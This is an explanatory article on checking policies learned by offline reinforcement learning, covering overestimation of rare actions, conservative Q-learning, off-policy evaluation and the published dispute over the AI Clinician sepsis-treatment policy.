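# Explaining and validating policies learned by offline reinforcement learning

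## What offline reinforcement learning produces and why it is hard to check

Offline reinforcement learning, called batch reinforcement learning in older papers, is a branch of machine learning that derives a rule for making decisions from records of past decisions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, observes what follows, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour. In the offline form, the program has only a fixed set of records and cannot try anything out. This approach is attractive in fields where experiments are expensive or dangerous, such as health care, education, robotics and driving. *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial by Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), gives the example of medicine, where a partly trained program cannot be allowed to treat patients but hospitals already hold records of past treatments.

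Offline reinforcement learning produces a policy, which is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Its recommendations may contradict established practice, as happened with the AI Clinician, a policy for treating sepsis in intensive care. Someone then has to judge whether the recommendation is an improvement or an error, usually without a safe way to test it first.

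### The basic terms, in a small example

Suppose a hospital holds the records of 1,000 patients with the same illness, 900 of them mild cases and 100 severe. The severe patients received either a high or a low dose of a drug:

| Severe patients | Records | Survived | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High dose | 95 | 57 | 60% |
| Low dose | 5 | 4 | 80% |

The state describes the situation when a decision is made. Here it is just "mild" or "severe", but in a real hospital it would include dozens of measurements. The action is the choice of dose. The reward is a number that scores what follows, such as 1 if the patient survives and 0 if not. The behaviour policy is whatever made the recorded decisions, in this case the doctors, who gave severe patients the high dose 95% of the time. Usually nobody has written the behaviour policy down, so analysts have to estimate it from the records. Prudencio,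 Maximo and Colombini (2022), in *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, note that this is difficult when the data mix the habits of several decision-makers. Support is the amount of data on a given action in a given kind of state. For the low dose in severe patients, it is five records.

Most real problems involve a sequence of decisions. A patient in intensive care may need a new one every few hours, and one recorded sequence of states, actions and rewards is a trajectory. The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, with later rewards counting for less:

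$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The value of a policy is the average return it would produce if someone used it, and the learner looks for the policy with the highest value.

Many methods find a policy by estimating the action-value function Q(s, a), which is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The learned policy takes the action with the highest Q in each state. The hospital example has only one decision per patient, so a learner can estimate Q from average outcomes. For severe patients, it estimates 0.60 for the high dose and 0.80 for the low dose, so it recommends the low dose, although the doctors gave the high dose in 95 cases out of 100.

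Prudencio and colleagues give two reasons not to simply imitate the doctors, or the most successful among them, and both matter for anyone checking the result. First, a good outcome may reflect luck, and averaging over many cases through Q helps to separate luck from good decisions. Second, a learner can join parts of different trajectories, such as the start of one patient's treatment and the continuation of another's, so it may recommend a course of treatment that no patient in the data received from start to finish.

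The definitions also assume that the state contains everything relevant to what happens next. Records seldom contain all of this information, but according to the same survey, most work in the field treats the recorded observations as the full state anyway.

### How rare actions come to look good

When decisions come in sequence, the learner cannot just average outcomes, because the outcome after today's dose depends on tomorrow's. Q-learning, a standard method, deals with this by building each estimate on the next one. For every recorded step, consisting of a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′, it computes a target

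$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

and moves Q(s, a) towards it. Many passes through the data follow. The records supply s, a, r and s′. They do not supply a′. The learner fills that in itself with whichever action currently has the highest Q in the next state, whether or not anyone ever took that action there.

Taking the maximum of the estimated values tends to overstate a state's value, because it favours overestimates. Suppose the next state allows four doses, each with a true survival chance of 60%. Three of the doses occur hundreds of times in the data, so their estimates are close to 0.60. The fourth occurs twice, so its estimate can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. There is a 36% chance (0.6 × 0.6) that both patients survived, in which case the fourth dose has the highest estimate and the state receives a value of 1. If one or both died, the highest estimate comes from another dose and the state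 receives a value of about 0.60. On average the state's value is 0.36 × 1 + 0.64 × 0.60, or about 0.74, although no dose is worth more than 0.60.

The inflated estimate then becomes part of the target for the preceding state, and in turn affects the targets for earlier states. Kumar, Tucker and Fu (2019) call this bootstrapping error in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*. The error starts with actions outside the data and accumulates through repeated updates.

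In large problems, a neural network replaces the table of Q-values and can assign a value to an action that has no records by extrapolating from data that look similar. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this problem extrapolation error. Missing data are its most obvious cause. A finite sample also misrepresents how likely one state is to follow another, and training fits the network best to situations that are common in the data but may be uncommon under the new policy. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such errors can be useful because they lead the program to try overrated actions, whose values fall when the results disappoint. Offline, the program gets no new results with which to correct these values.

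Fujimoto and colleagues showed how much damage this does on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with a widely used algorithm called DDPG. Their strongest evidence came from training two programs at the same time, with the same algorithm and the same stream of data. Only one of them chose the actions, and the other did far worse in every trial. In another experiment, even a program trained on a million steps from a trained expert soon drifted to actions the expert would not have taken, because it overrated them, and its value estimates diverged. Using a large data set with deliberately varied actions did not solve the problem either.

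Collecting more of the same data does not solve the problem either. Levine and colleagues reproduce a test from the 2019 work on bootstrapping error in which performance on a simulated running task rose and then collapsed as training continued. Larger data sets did not generally prevent the collapse, so it differs from ordinary overfitting, where a model memorises too small a sample.

Overestimation is not inevitable. If the behaviour policy chose its actions at random, no action is rare and standard algorithms can do well. Levine and colleagues also mention a robot that learned to grasp objects from about 500,000 logged attempts, though further practice still improved it considerably. The risk is greatest when the records show little variety in actions. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested existing algorithms on Atari video games, using data from a single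 behaviour policy, and found that they performed worse than that policy. Medical records probably also show little variety, since doctors treating similar patients tend to do similar things.

### Conservative methods and their price

Conservative methods make poorly supported actions less attractive to the learner. Fujimoto and colleagues proposed an early version, which generates candidate actions resembling the recorded ones and chooses the best among those. Conservative Q-learning leaves the choice of actions open and changes the values. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

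$$\alpha \left( \text{average } Q \text{ of actions the learner favours} - \text{average } Q \text{ of recorded actions} \right)$$

Training therefore lowers the values of actions that currently look best and raises the values of actions in the data. These effects cancel when the actions are the same, but if the learner favours actions that are rare in the data, their values fall. The paper proves that if the strength α is large enough, the policy's estimated value will, with high probability, not exceed its true value in any recorded state. The required α shrinks as the number of records grows.

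The guarantee covers only the average Q-value over the actions the policy takes. The Q-value of an individual action can still be too high, particularly if that action is common in the data. A doctor would be wrong to read two such Q-values as survival rates. The basic proof also assumes that every action has some chance of appearing in every recorded state, which will not be true of many real data sets.

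Conservative Q-learning can also miss good actions. In the formula behind the guarantee, if a policy always picks an action that the behaviour policy chose with probability p, its value in that state is lowered by α times (1/p − 1), before any effect of later states. The factor (1/p − 1) is 1 for an action chosen half the time and 19 for one chosen 5% of the time, whether the action is good or bad. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that conservative Q-learning did worse on two simulated movement tasks as the share of random data mixed with expert data grew. Some of that decline may come from having fewer expert records to learn from. Levine and colleagues suspected in 2020 that excessive pessimism was among the bigger obstacles to better results, and left open how to adjust the degree of caution.

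A surprising recommendation that a policy still makes under a strong penalty deserves somewhat more attention than one from plain Q-learning. But developers choose the penalty's strength, α, and the fact that a conservative policy stays close to current practice is not evidence that current practice is best.

### Why a held-out test set cannot settle the matter

Developers of an image classifier keep back some of their labelled pictures and count the finished program's errors on them. This does not work for a policy. Suppose the developers keep back the record of a severely ill patient from the hospital example who received the high dose and survived, and the policy recommends the low dose. The record cannot show whether that recommendation is right, because it contains only the outcome of the high dose. Levine and colleagues describe offline reinforcement learning as answering "what if"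 questions, whereas standard testing assumes that future cases will resemble the recorded ones. A policy can improve on the doctors' decisions only by departing from them.

Some metrics can be computed on held-out records, but they don't measure how well the policy would perform. Agreement with the doctors measures imitation, so a policy that copied them exactly would get a perfect score without improving on their decisions. Checking how well Q predicts its own targets on unseen steps is hardly better, because each target includes Q's estimate for the action the learner would take next. If the network consistently overrates that action, the prediction and the target can match and both be wrong.

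Even for pure imitation, accuracy on held-out records can be misleading. Levine and colleagues cite a result about a program trained on records that give the correct action for every state. The program has an error rate of ε on states like the recorded ones and makes H decisions in a row. If it met only such states, it would make about Hε mistakes. But one mistake can lead to unfamiliar states where it makes more, so the best available guarantee on the number of mistakes grows with H²ε. For 20 decisions and an error rate of 1%, Hε is 0.2 and H²ε is 4.

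Off-policy evaluation addresses this gap by estimating how well a new policy would perform, using data collected under another policy, called the behaviour policy. It typically gives more weight to recorded trajectories that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. Developers use it to choose between candidate policies and, in some versions, to obtain a lower bound on performance before anyone acts on a policy's recommendations. The method relies on overlap between the two policies. Levine and colleagues explain that the estimates vary too much to be usable when the new policy differs greatly from the behaviour policy, especially over long sequences of decisions. The method is therefore least reliable for recommendations that depart furthest from the recorded decisions, which are also the ones that most need checking.

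A simulator, a program that produces the next state and reward for any action, would offer a way around this if it were trustworthy. But a simulator built from the same records has the same gaps, and a policy optimised in it can end up choosing actions for which the simulator wrongly predicts good results.

### Interpretable policies and explanations added afterwards

Because numerical evaluation leaves much uncertain about a policy, people who have to approve one want to see how it decides. An interpretable policy is one that a person can read and follow, such as a small decision tree that selects a dose using a few facts about the patient. A deep neural network can't be read this way, so developers who use one have to add an explanation after training. They may fit a surrogate, which is a simpler model that imitates the policy. They may also produce a saliency map, which highlights the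 parts of the state that affected a decision, or a sentence that explains the decision in ordinary language.

An explanation added to a policy can be wrong about it, and fidelity is the usual term for how closely the two match. An interpretable policy avoids this problem because people read the same rule that runs. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) notes that people reading a surrogate see an approximation, which may fail in situations absent from the examples used to fit it. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) describes a program that plays a Mario game and a decision-tree surrogate that did not match its performance. Deeper trees earned more reward, but their decision paths were longer and harder to understand.

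Explanations in words can also sound sensible but have no connection to how the policy reached its decision, because some systems learn to produce them from examples in which people gave reasons for actions. Milani and colleagues caution against such rationalisations because they may increase trust without justification. Even a decision tree that is easy to read can be medically wrong.

### What different people need to find out

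How much an explanation helps depends on who is asking for it. Gajcin and Dusparic distinguish developers, expert users and non-experts, and their account also applies to offline policies, with some additions.

Before release, developers need to know whether the policy does what they intended. It may rely on a coincidence in the data or exploit a badly chosen reward, like the robot vacuum cleaner in a stock example that ejects dust to collect it again. With offline learning, developers also need to know whether enough data supports the policy's decisions. In the hospital example, a developer would want to trace the 80% figure to the records behind it and count them.

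Practitioners, meaning people trained in the field where the policy is used, such as intensive care doctors, handle one case at a time and are responsible for their decisions. They need to know whether the policy's advice applies to this patient, which features of the case it depends on, whether those features make medical sense, and when to overrule it. They often know things about the patient that were never recorded, so a recommendation alone, even with a value attached, gives them little to compare with their own judgement.

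Non-experts, such as the patient or the family, cannot check the algorithm or the medical reasoning. According to Gajcin and Dusparic, they need reasons to trust the system, some assurance that its decisions are fair, and an idea of what would have to change for it to decide differently. The standard example of the last need is a loan applicant who learns what to change in the next application. A severely ill patient can change less, and is more likely to ask why she should receive a dose that most patients like her did not.

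Research on explaining reinforcement learning has focused more on developers and experts than on non-experts. Of the twelve kinds of explanation method in Gajcin and Dusparic's overview table, nine are meant for developers or experts, three for everyone, and none specifically for non-experts.

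## Deciding whether a surprising recommendation is a discovery or an error

When a policy recommends something its users wouldn't have chosen, the recommendation may reflect something they missed, or it may be wrong. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) lists the need for explanation among nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning outside research. The people who own and operate real systems, such as the cooling plant of a data centre, want reassurance about what a controller's actions are meant to achieve and some insight into how it fails. If a policy controls the system in an unexpected way, the owners need to understand where its actions lead in the longer term before they will accept it. After a mistake, they need to find its source.

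This is an argument about acceptance, and owners can accept a bad policy because its explanation sounds good. For validation, an explanation is useful if it exposes something that people can compare with the data or with expert knowledge. Five checks cover many of the ways in which surprising advice goes wrong:

1. Support: do the data contain enough cases of the recommended action in similar states?
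2. Confounding: did an unrecorded factor affect both the treatment and the outcome?
3. Reward: does the number that the policy maximises match what people want?
4. Modelling choices: would the advice stay the same if developers had divided up the patients, doses or hours differently?
5. Known hazards: does the policy recommend anything that experts already consider dangerous?

The order saves work. If only five records lie behind a recommendation, there is little point in debating the reward.

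### Support and confounding in the hospital example

In the hospital example, 4 of 5 severe patients survived on the low dose, against 60% on the high dose. A confidence interval shows how much uncertainty five records leave. The Wilson interval suits small samples. It contains every true survival rate p that lies close enough to the observed rate p̂ among n patients, where "close enough" means

$$|\hat{p} - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

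The factor 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. Solving for p, with z = 1.96, gives the two limits:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For the low dose, p̂ is 0.8 and n is 5, so the limits are (1.184 ± 0.520)/1.768, or about 38% and 96%. For the high dose, they are about 50% and 69%. The low dose could therefore be much better than the high dose or much worse. Even if its true survival rate were 60%, at least four of five patients would survive about a third of the time. One more death would have made the two observed rates equal.

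The interval is also too favorable to the policy, because it is calculated as if the comparison were chosen before seeing the data, but the learner picked the highest of several estimates.

More records would help with this. If 80 of 100 low-dose patients had survived, the interval would run from 71% to 87%, entirely above the one for the high dose. But the low dose could still be the worse treatment, because the patients who received it may have differed from the others. Perhaps the doctors noticed that some severe patients were already recovering, did not write this down, and gave a few of them less of the drug because they needed less. The following invented figures add up to the same totals as before:

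| Severe patients | Survived on high dose | Survived on low dose |
|---|---|---|
| Already recovering | 14 of 15 (93%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| Not yet recovering | 43 of 80 (54%) | no patients |
| All | 57 of 95 (60%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |

Among the recovering patients, the high dose did slightly better. For the other 80, the data contain no evidence about the low dose. Recovery is a confounder because it affected both the choice of dose and the chance of survival. It also hides a lack of support, since the five cases that seem relevant do not cover most severe patients. Ten times as many records from the same doctors would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

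An analyst cannot detect this from the recorded variables alone. Someone has to ask the doctors why those five patients received less, or look for the reason in the doctors' notes. Off-policy evaluation does not detect it either. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an experiment in which Oberst and Sontag generated records with a sepsis simulator and learned a model from how often each state transition occurred. They evaluated a policy by reweighting the recorded trajectories and by using the learned model. Both estimates were too optimistic, and the policy performed poorly when they ran it in the simulator. The review calls the experiment rather simplified but uses it to illustrate the possible effects of unrecorded confounders and limited data.

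According to the same review, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues had already warned in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) that confounding can affect reinforcement learning. Their co-authors included Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, who developed the AI Clinician.

### The AI Clinician and its advice

Sepsis is a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure. Doctors in intensive care often treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by constricting blood vessels. Nobody knows the best balance between the two, and practice varies widely. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented a policy that recommends doses of both.

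They developed it on 17,083 admissions to the intensive care units of a Boston teaching hospital and tested it on another 79,073 from 128 units across the United States. For each patient, they took up to 72 hours of data around the start of sepsis, divided it into four-hour steps, and described each step by 48 variables. A clustering algorithm sorted similar descriptions into 750 groups, which served as the states. They divided each treatment into five dose levels, including none, and used the 25 possible combinations as the actions. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 if not, with no intermediate rewards.

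The learning method was simpler than the neural networks of the previous section. The developers counted how often each action led from one state to another, and computed the policy with the highest expected return according to those counts. They ignored transitions that occurred fewer than five times, and excluded patients whose treatment had been withdrawn, because their doctors were no longer trying to prolong life.

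The resulting policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. In the second database, doctors gave vasopressors 17% of the time, while the policy recommended them 30% of the time. The policy's estimated value there was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. Without discounting, those values would correspond to survival rates of about 92% and 78%. This conversion is rough, since about 84% of these patients left hospital alive, but it indicates the size of the estimated improvement.

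The paper also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give doses close to the recommended ones. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a patient who received much more fluid than the policy advised may already have been sicker. The published graph also used each patient's average difference in dose, so a patient who received a litre more than recommended and later a litre less counted as a match. The evidence for the policy therefore consists mainly of the estimated values.

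### The dispute over its estimated value

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed to an odd result in the original AI Clinician paper. The model's developers had built 500 versions of it from different divisions of the data and used each to estimate the value of several policies, including one that gave no drugs to anybody. In most versions, this zero-drug policy scored higher than the doctors, which would mean that hospitals should stop giving septic patients fluids and vasopressors.

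The cause lies in the evaluation method, weighted importance sampling. It multiplies the following ratio over all the steps of a recorded trajectory, and uses the product as that trajectory's weight in the average:

$$\frac{\text{probability of the recorded action under the new policy}}{\text{probability of the recorded action under the behaviour policy}}$$

Suppose doctors treat ten patients. Six have mild sepsis, receive no drugs and survive. The other four are severely ill and receive drugs, and two of them die. The survival rate under the doctors' treatment is 80%. A zero-drug policy would never have given those drugs, so the four severe cases get a weight of zero and the policy's estimated survival rate is 100%.

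Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied to the critique the following month in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They agreed that the method evaluates the zero-drug policy only on the healthiest patients, but denied that the same bias explains their own policy's score. If it did, they argued, their policy would mostly recommend giving nothing, but it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave.

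That deals with the zero-drug comparison, but not with a broader objection. To keep the weights above zero, the developers let the policy take its recommended action 99% of the time and split the remaining 1% equally among the other 24 actions. If a doctor chose one of those 24, and doctors choose it half the time in that state, the trajectory's weight shrinks by a factor of about 1,200. Jeter and colleagues argued that when very sick patients die despite good care, their deaths count against the doctors but hardly count against a policy that would have treated them differently. Komorowski and colleagues replied that little can be inferred where the doctors and the policy disagree, whichever is right, and that nothing indicated a preference for the least sick patients. Even if Komorowski and colleagues are correct, the estimate provides little information about decisions where the policy's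 advice is surprising.

The reply reported that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. In the other 237, almost a third, they had chosen it at most 5% of the time. The minimum of five recorded transitions is low, since five records left a range from 38% to 96% in the hospital example. The reply also reported that the model predicted mortality of 22.47%, against 22.5% in the data. But that test simulated the doctors' policy, for which the data are plentiful, so it does not show how well the model predicts the results of rarer actions.

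Jeter and colleagues also built their own version, using one-hour steps and 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. In one patient, mean arterial pressure, the average pressure in the arteries, stayed below the recommended minimum of 65 mm Hg for much of a 15-hour period while their policy advised no treatment. They suspected confounding. The sickest patients receive the most drugs and die most often, so a learner can associate the drugs with death. Komorowski and colleagues objected that the example came from a single patient and a different model. They added that the patient's doctors had also tolerated a pressure of about 50 for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressors, probably for some external reason. That is a fair answer to a single case, but such a reason would itself be the kind of unrecorded information that can mislead a policy.

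To explain the policy in the original paper, Komorowski and colleagues trained random forests, which are large collections of decision trees, to predict when doctors gave each drug and when the policy recommended it. They ranked the patient variables by their importance for these predictions and took the ranking as confirmation that the policy relied on sensible ones. Jeter and colleagues replied that the ranking reveals nothing about individual recommendations. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that limit but defended the method as an overall summary. Even as a summary, the ranking does little to validate the policy, because blood pressure could rank first whether the policy treats low pressure or wrongly leaves it untreated.

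### What the reward leaves out

The AI Clinician's reward depends only on whether the patient survives. Jeter and colleagues considered this a mistake, because fluids and vasopressors correct low blood pressure over minutes or hours and do not treat the infection. They argued that without a reward for restoring blood pressure, the policy cannot learn how doses and pressure are related, and may give vasopressors to patients whose pressure is normal.

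Komorowski and colleagues cited trial evidence to defend basing the reward only on survival. Treatments that improve short-term measures such as blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels can reduce long-term survival, and trials comparing blood pressure targets in sepsis had found no difference in mortality. On this view, rewarding normal blood pressure would build into the policy the habits it was supposed to test. The defence is reasonable, but trajectories in the data averaged about 14 steps, so a reward given only at the end leaves one outcome as evidence about some 14 decisions, which makes the effect of each decision harder to estimate. The reward is also the same for a patient who survives with permanent kidney damage as for one who recovers fully.

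Dulac-Arnold and colleagues regard such disputes as normal. Owners of a system often do not know exactly what they want to optimise, and once a policy improves one measure, they discover others they also care about. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues advise reporting each component of the objective separately and examining results for different groups as well as the average. For a sepsis policy, developers could show estimated survival next to hours of low blood pressure, total fluid and organ damage. If the recommended vasopressors improved survival but increased kidney damage, doctors could then judge whether the trade-off was acceptable.

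### Whether the advice depends on modelling choices

Vasopressors act almost immediately, yet the AI Clinician summarises each patient in four-hour steps. It averages most measurements within a step and records the highest vasopressor dose. Suppose a patient's mean arterial pressure is 50 for the first hour, a doctor gives a vasopressor, and the pressure stays at 75 for the next three hours. The average is about 69, which is above the minimum of 65. The data then contain a patient with acceptable blood pressure who received a vasopressor, and if the patient survives, the treatment looks like a good choice for such patients. Jeter and colleagues described this problem in their critique. Komorowski and colleagues replied that four hours was "quite coarse" and an initial compromise between the available data and the speed at which patients change.

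Most later studies of sepsis kept the four-hour step anyway. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on 18,377 intensive care stays from the same Boston database. They paired each state with the treatment given in the following step, which makes a drug less likely to be paired with the blood pressure it has already corrected. To compare policies fairly, they translated each policy's actions so that they could evaluate it on data divided at any of the four step sizes.

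They trained the policies with the method of Fujimoto and colleagues, which excludes actions that doctors rarely took, and estimated the doctors' behaviour in two ways. The first method looked up similar recorded cases and stayed fixed during training. With this method, policies learned with time steps of one or two hours were the most stable and did best overall. When they used a neural network instead, the pattern across step sizes was different and more of the estimates of policy performance fell below the doctors' results.

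The differences were also small. On data divided into four-hour steps, the policies trained at one, two and four hours had estimated survival rates of 94.87%, 94.87% and 94.92%. The doctors' rate was 94.09%, which is within all three confidence intervals. On one-hour data, where a policy has more chances to disagree with the doctors, the estimates for the one-hour and two-hour policies were based on the equivalent of fewer than 50 patients, out of roughly 2,750 in the test set. The study therefore gives reasons to try shorter steps, but does not show that the AI Clinician's advice resulted from the four-hour step. Sun and Tang note that their own policies still chose actions very different from the doctors', which may limit the policies' usefulness.

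A surprising recommendation can also result from how the model was selected or when its data became available. The AI Clinician's developers chose the final model from 500 candidates because it had the highest lower bound on estimated value. This can favour models whose estimates are too high by chance, just as picking the highest Q-value favours actions whose estimates are too high by chance. Testing the chosen model on a second database reduces some of this risk. A reviewer could also check how many of the 500 models give the same advice for a given patient. The 2018 paper acknowledged that the policy had access to some laboratory results before doctors would have seen them. A recommendation that depends on such a result may look like insight, but it could not have been made at the bedside.

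### Testing for known hazards

Experts can recognise some decisions as dangerous without estimating the value of a policy. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, tested the AI Clinician for four of them. The team included three of the policy's developers. Because there is no agreed best treatment for sepsis and no good simulator, they relied on expert opinion and the medical literature to define situations in which a patient would probably receive too much or too little of a treatment. They then looked for these situations among 984,269 decision points in the Boston data:

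| Hazard | Patient's condition | Dangerous decision | Decision points with this condition | Share where doctors took the dangerous decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mean arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and little or no fluid (at most 20 mL an hour) | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| B | Mean arterial pressure above 95 | Highest vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| C | Mean arterial pressure of 55 or less, and signs of low blood volume | No fluid | 661 | 53.8% |
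| D | Mean arterial pressure of 75 or more, and signs of excess fluid | Highest fluid dose | 9,409 | 37.4% |

The policy chose the dangerous decision significantly less often than doctors in hazards A, B and D. The difference was not significant in hazard C, which was rare. Across all four hazards, doctors made 21,489 dangerous decisions and the policy made 20,079, about 6.6% fewer.

However, these totals also imply that the policy would give almost no treatment at 44% or more of the decision points with very low blood pressure, which is hazard A. Even if the policy had done no better than doctors in hazards B and D, and had made the wrong choice in every case of hazard C, those three would account for only 7,164 of its dangerous decisions, leaving at least 12,915 for hazard A. Jeter and colleagues had found the same behaviour in their own model, for one patient. The hazard test suggests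 that it is common in the original policy too, although doctors did it even more often.

Some of these decisions may have been deliberate. Festor and colleagues trained another model to predict when doctors would make a dangerous decision, and used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its input features, to see which kinds of patients were involved. The patients in hazard A tended to be less ill, so doctors may have tolerated low pressure in people who were otherwise doing well. Some dying patients probably remained in the data despite the attempt to exclude them. Conversely, doctors sometimes keep blood pressure unusually high on purpose after a brain haemorrhage. A recommendation that counts as dangerous on such a list is a reason to review the case, and a doctor may find that it was justified.

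The team then retrained the policy with a reward that subtracted 30 points whenever a decision met one of the four definitions. They found by trial and error that this penalty was large enough to change the policy. The new policy made 18,929 dangerous decisions, 12% fewer than doctors, and recommended low doses of vasopressor more often. By the same calculation as before, it would still leave at least 40% of the hazard A cases almost untreated.

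Festor and colleagues conclude that the change improved safety without substantially reducing performance. The evidence on performance is weak. The estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90, although some fall was expected because the new reward includes penalties. The doctors' value was about 0. On the original scale, 99.5 would mean that almost every patient survived and 0 that half of them died, and neither resembles actual sepsis mortality. The evidence on safety is better but also limited. The team penalised dangerous decisions, then counted those same decisions in the training data, and did not estimate how many patients they would have harmed. They also list hazards they did not test, such as giving fluids to patients with heart failure.

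Hazard tests are also unsuited to recognising discoveries, because they compare a policy with what experts already believe. If a patient with very low blood pressure did better without treatment, the penalty would still train the policy against withholding it. The risk of suppressing a discovery is acceptable for decisions that experts have strong reasons to fear, but it grows as developers add rules that only reflect custom.

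### Whether to reject all surprising advice

If a hospital ignored every recommendation that differs from its doctors' usual practice, it would prevent many errors but lose most of the reason for using reinforcement learning. In *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2022) note that a policy that imitates doctors learns their mistakes, while one trained only on outcomes may recommend treatments so different from theirs that following it would be risky.

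Their solution combines both aims in the quantity that training minimises:

$$\varepsilon L_{RL} + (1-\varepsilon) L_{SL}$$

The first term falls as the estimated return rises, and the second falls as the recommendations get closer to the doctors' prescriptions. The policy only imitates the doctors when ε is 0 and only maximizes the estimated return when ε is 1. The hospital that rejects all surprising recommendations has in effect set ε to 0. Guo and colleagues trained such a policy on records of 13,762 patients with coronary heart disease, and found that it agreed with doctors much more often about patients who survived than about those who died. This could be because the policy avoided the doctors' mistakes, or because dying patients received unusual treatment when they were already very ill, so the pattern alone does not show which value of ε is right.

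A policy that never surprised anyone could still be useful by making treatment more consistent between doctors. The AI Clinician's developers hoped for that, but they also wanted more. Jeter and colleagues argued that two-thirds of the patients had received no vasopressors and so did not need the policy's advice. Komorowski and colleagues replied that this treats doctors as the gold standard, and that algorithms may point to treatments that are "new or infrequent". However, they had limited the policy to actions that doctors had taken fairly often, so it could recommend a minority practice but not a new one.

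Minority practices are also easier to test. If some doctors already start vasopressors early and others wait, a trial can compare the two without exposing anyone to an untried treatment. By the time of the reply, a small trial had suggested a benefit from giving less fluid in septic shock, and another had found that earlier vasopressors brought shock under control more often. Both results agree with the general direction of the AI Clinician's advice, but they do not confirm its doses for particular patients, and better control of shock does not necessarily improve survival. The developers said that the policy was nowhere near ready for use and needed testing on new patients.

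Surprising advice can therefore be worth investigating before it is safe to follow, and the next step depends on which check it fails. Advice that has good support in the data and passes the other checks is a candidate for a trial. If support is missing, someone has to collect more data first. If the advice involves a known hazard, the system should withhold it unless a doctor can explain why this patient is an exception. The low dose in the hospital example appears in too few records to justify a trial, but researchers can still ask the doctors why they gave it to those five patients.

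## Finding the records on which a value estimate depends

An analyst can easily count the five records that support the low dose in the hospital example, but it is harder to find the records that support the estimated value of a whole policy. The AI Clinician's score of 84.5 combines thousands of patient records with very unequal weights, and the score alone doesn't show which patients affected it most. How an analyst can identify them depends on how the estimate was made. Two common methods are importance sampling, which reweights whole trajectories, and fitted Q-evaluation, which passes values back from each step to the one before.

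### Importance sampling and effective sample size

For n recorded trajectories, importance sampling estimates the value of a new policy π as

$$\hat{V} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i R_i, \qquad w_i = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

R_i is the return of trajectory i, and μ is the behaviour policy. The weight w_i is the same product of probability ratios as in the dispute over the AI Clinician. The weighted version, which the AI Clinician's developers used, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n. This adds some bias but makes the estimates less variable.

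Suppose the new policy always gives severe patients the low dose. The doctors did so 5% of the time, so each low-dose record gets a weight of 1/0.05, or 20. The 95 high-dose records get a weight of zero because the policy never gives severe patients that dose. Four of the five low-dose patients survived, so the estimate for all 100 severe patients is (4 × 20)/100, or 0.80, which is the survival rate of those five patients.

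Matsson (2023), in *Understanding and Evaluating Policies for Sequential Decision-Making*, describes a simple check on such estimates. The effective sample size indicates how many records contribute to the result:

$$n_e = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

For the severe patients it is (5 × 20)²/(5 × 20²), or 5. If all 100 records had equal weights, it would be 100.

An effective sample size calculated for the whole data set can hide the problem. Suppose the policy treats the 900 mild patients exactly as the doctors did, so that each of their records has a weight of 1. The effective sample size for all 1,000 patients is then 1,000²/2,900, or about 345. Although that seems large enough, the estimated value of the only change the policy makes still depends on five records.

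Longer sequences leave fewer usable trajectories, because a trajectory's weight is a product over its steps. Suppose a stay lasts 10 steps and doctors choose the policy's action half the time at each step. Their actions will match the policy's at every step in about 1 of 1,024 trajectories. That trajectory gets a weight of 1,024 and the others get zero, so a database of 10,000 stays would contain about ten usable ones.

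In a 2018 paper, Gottesman and colleagues used records of 19,275 sepsis patients whose stays averaged 13 steps. They repeatedly learned a policy from 80% of the data and estimated its value on the rest. The unweighted estimates spanned a range many orders of magnitude wider than the possible range of −100 to +100. The weighted estimates were more realistic, but the team could not firmly conclude whether the learned policy was better than the doctors' treatment, random treatment or no treatment.

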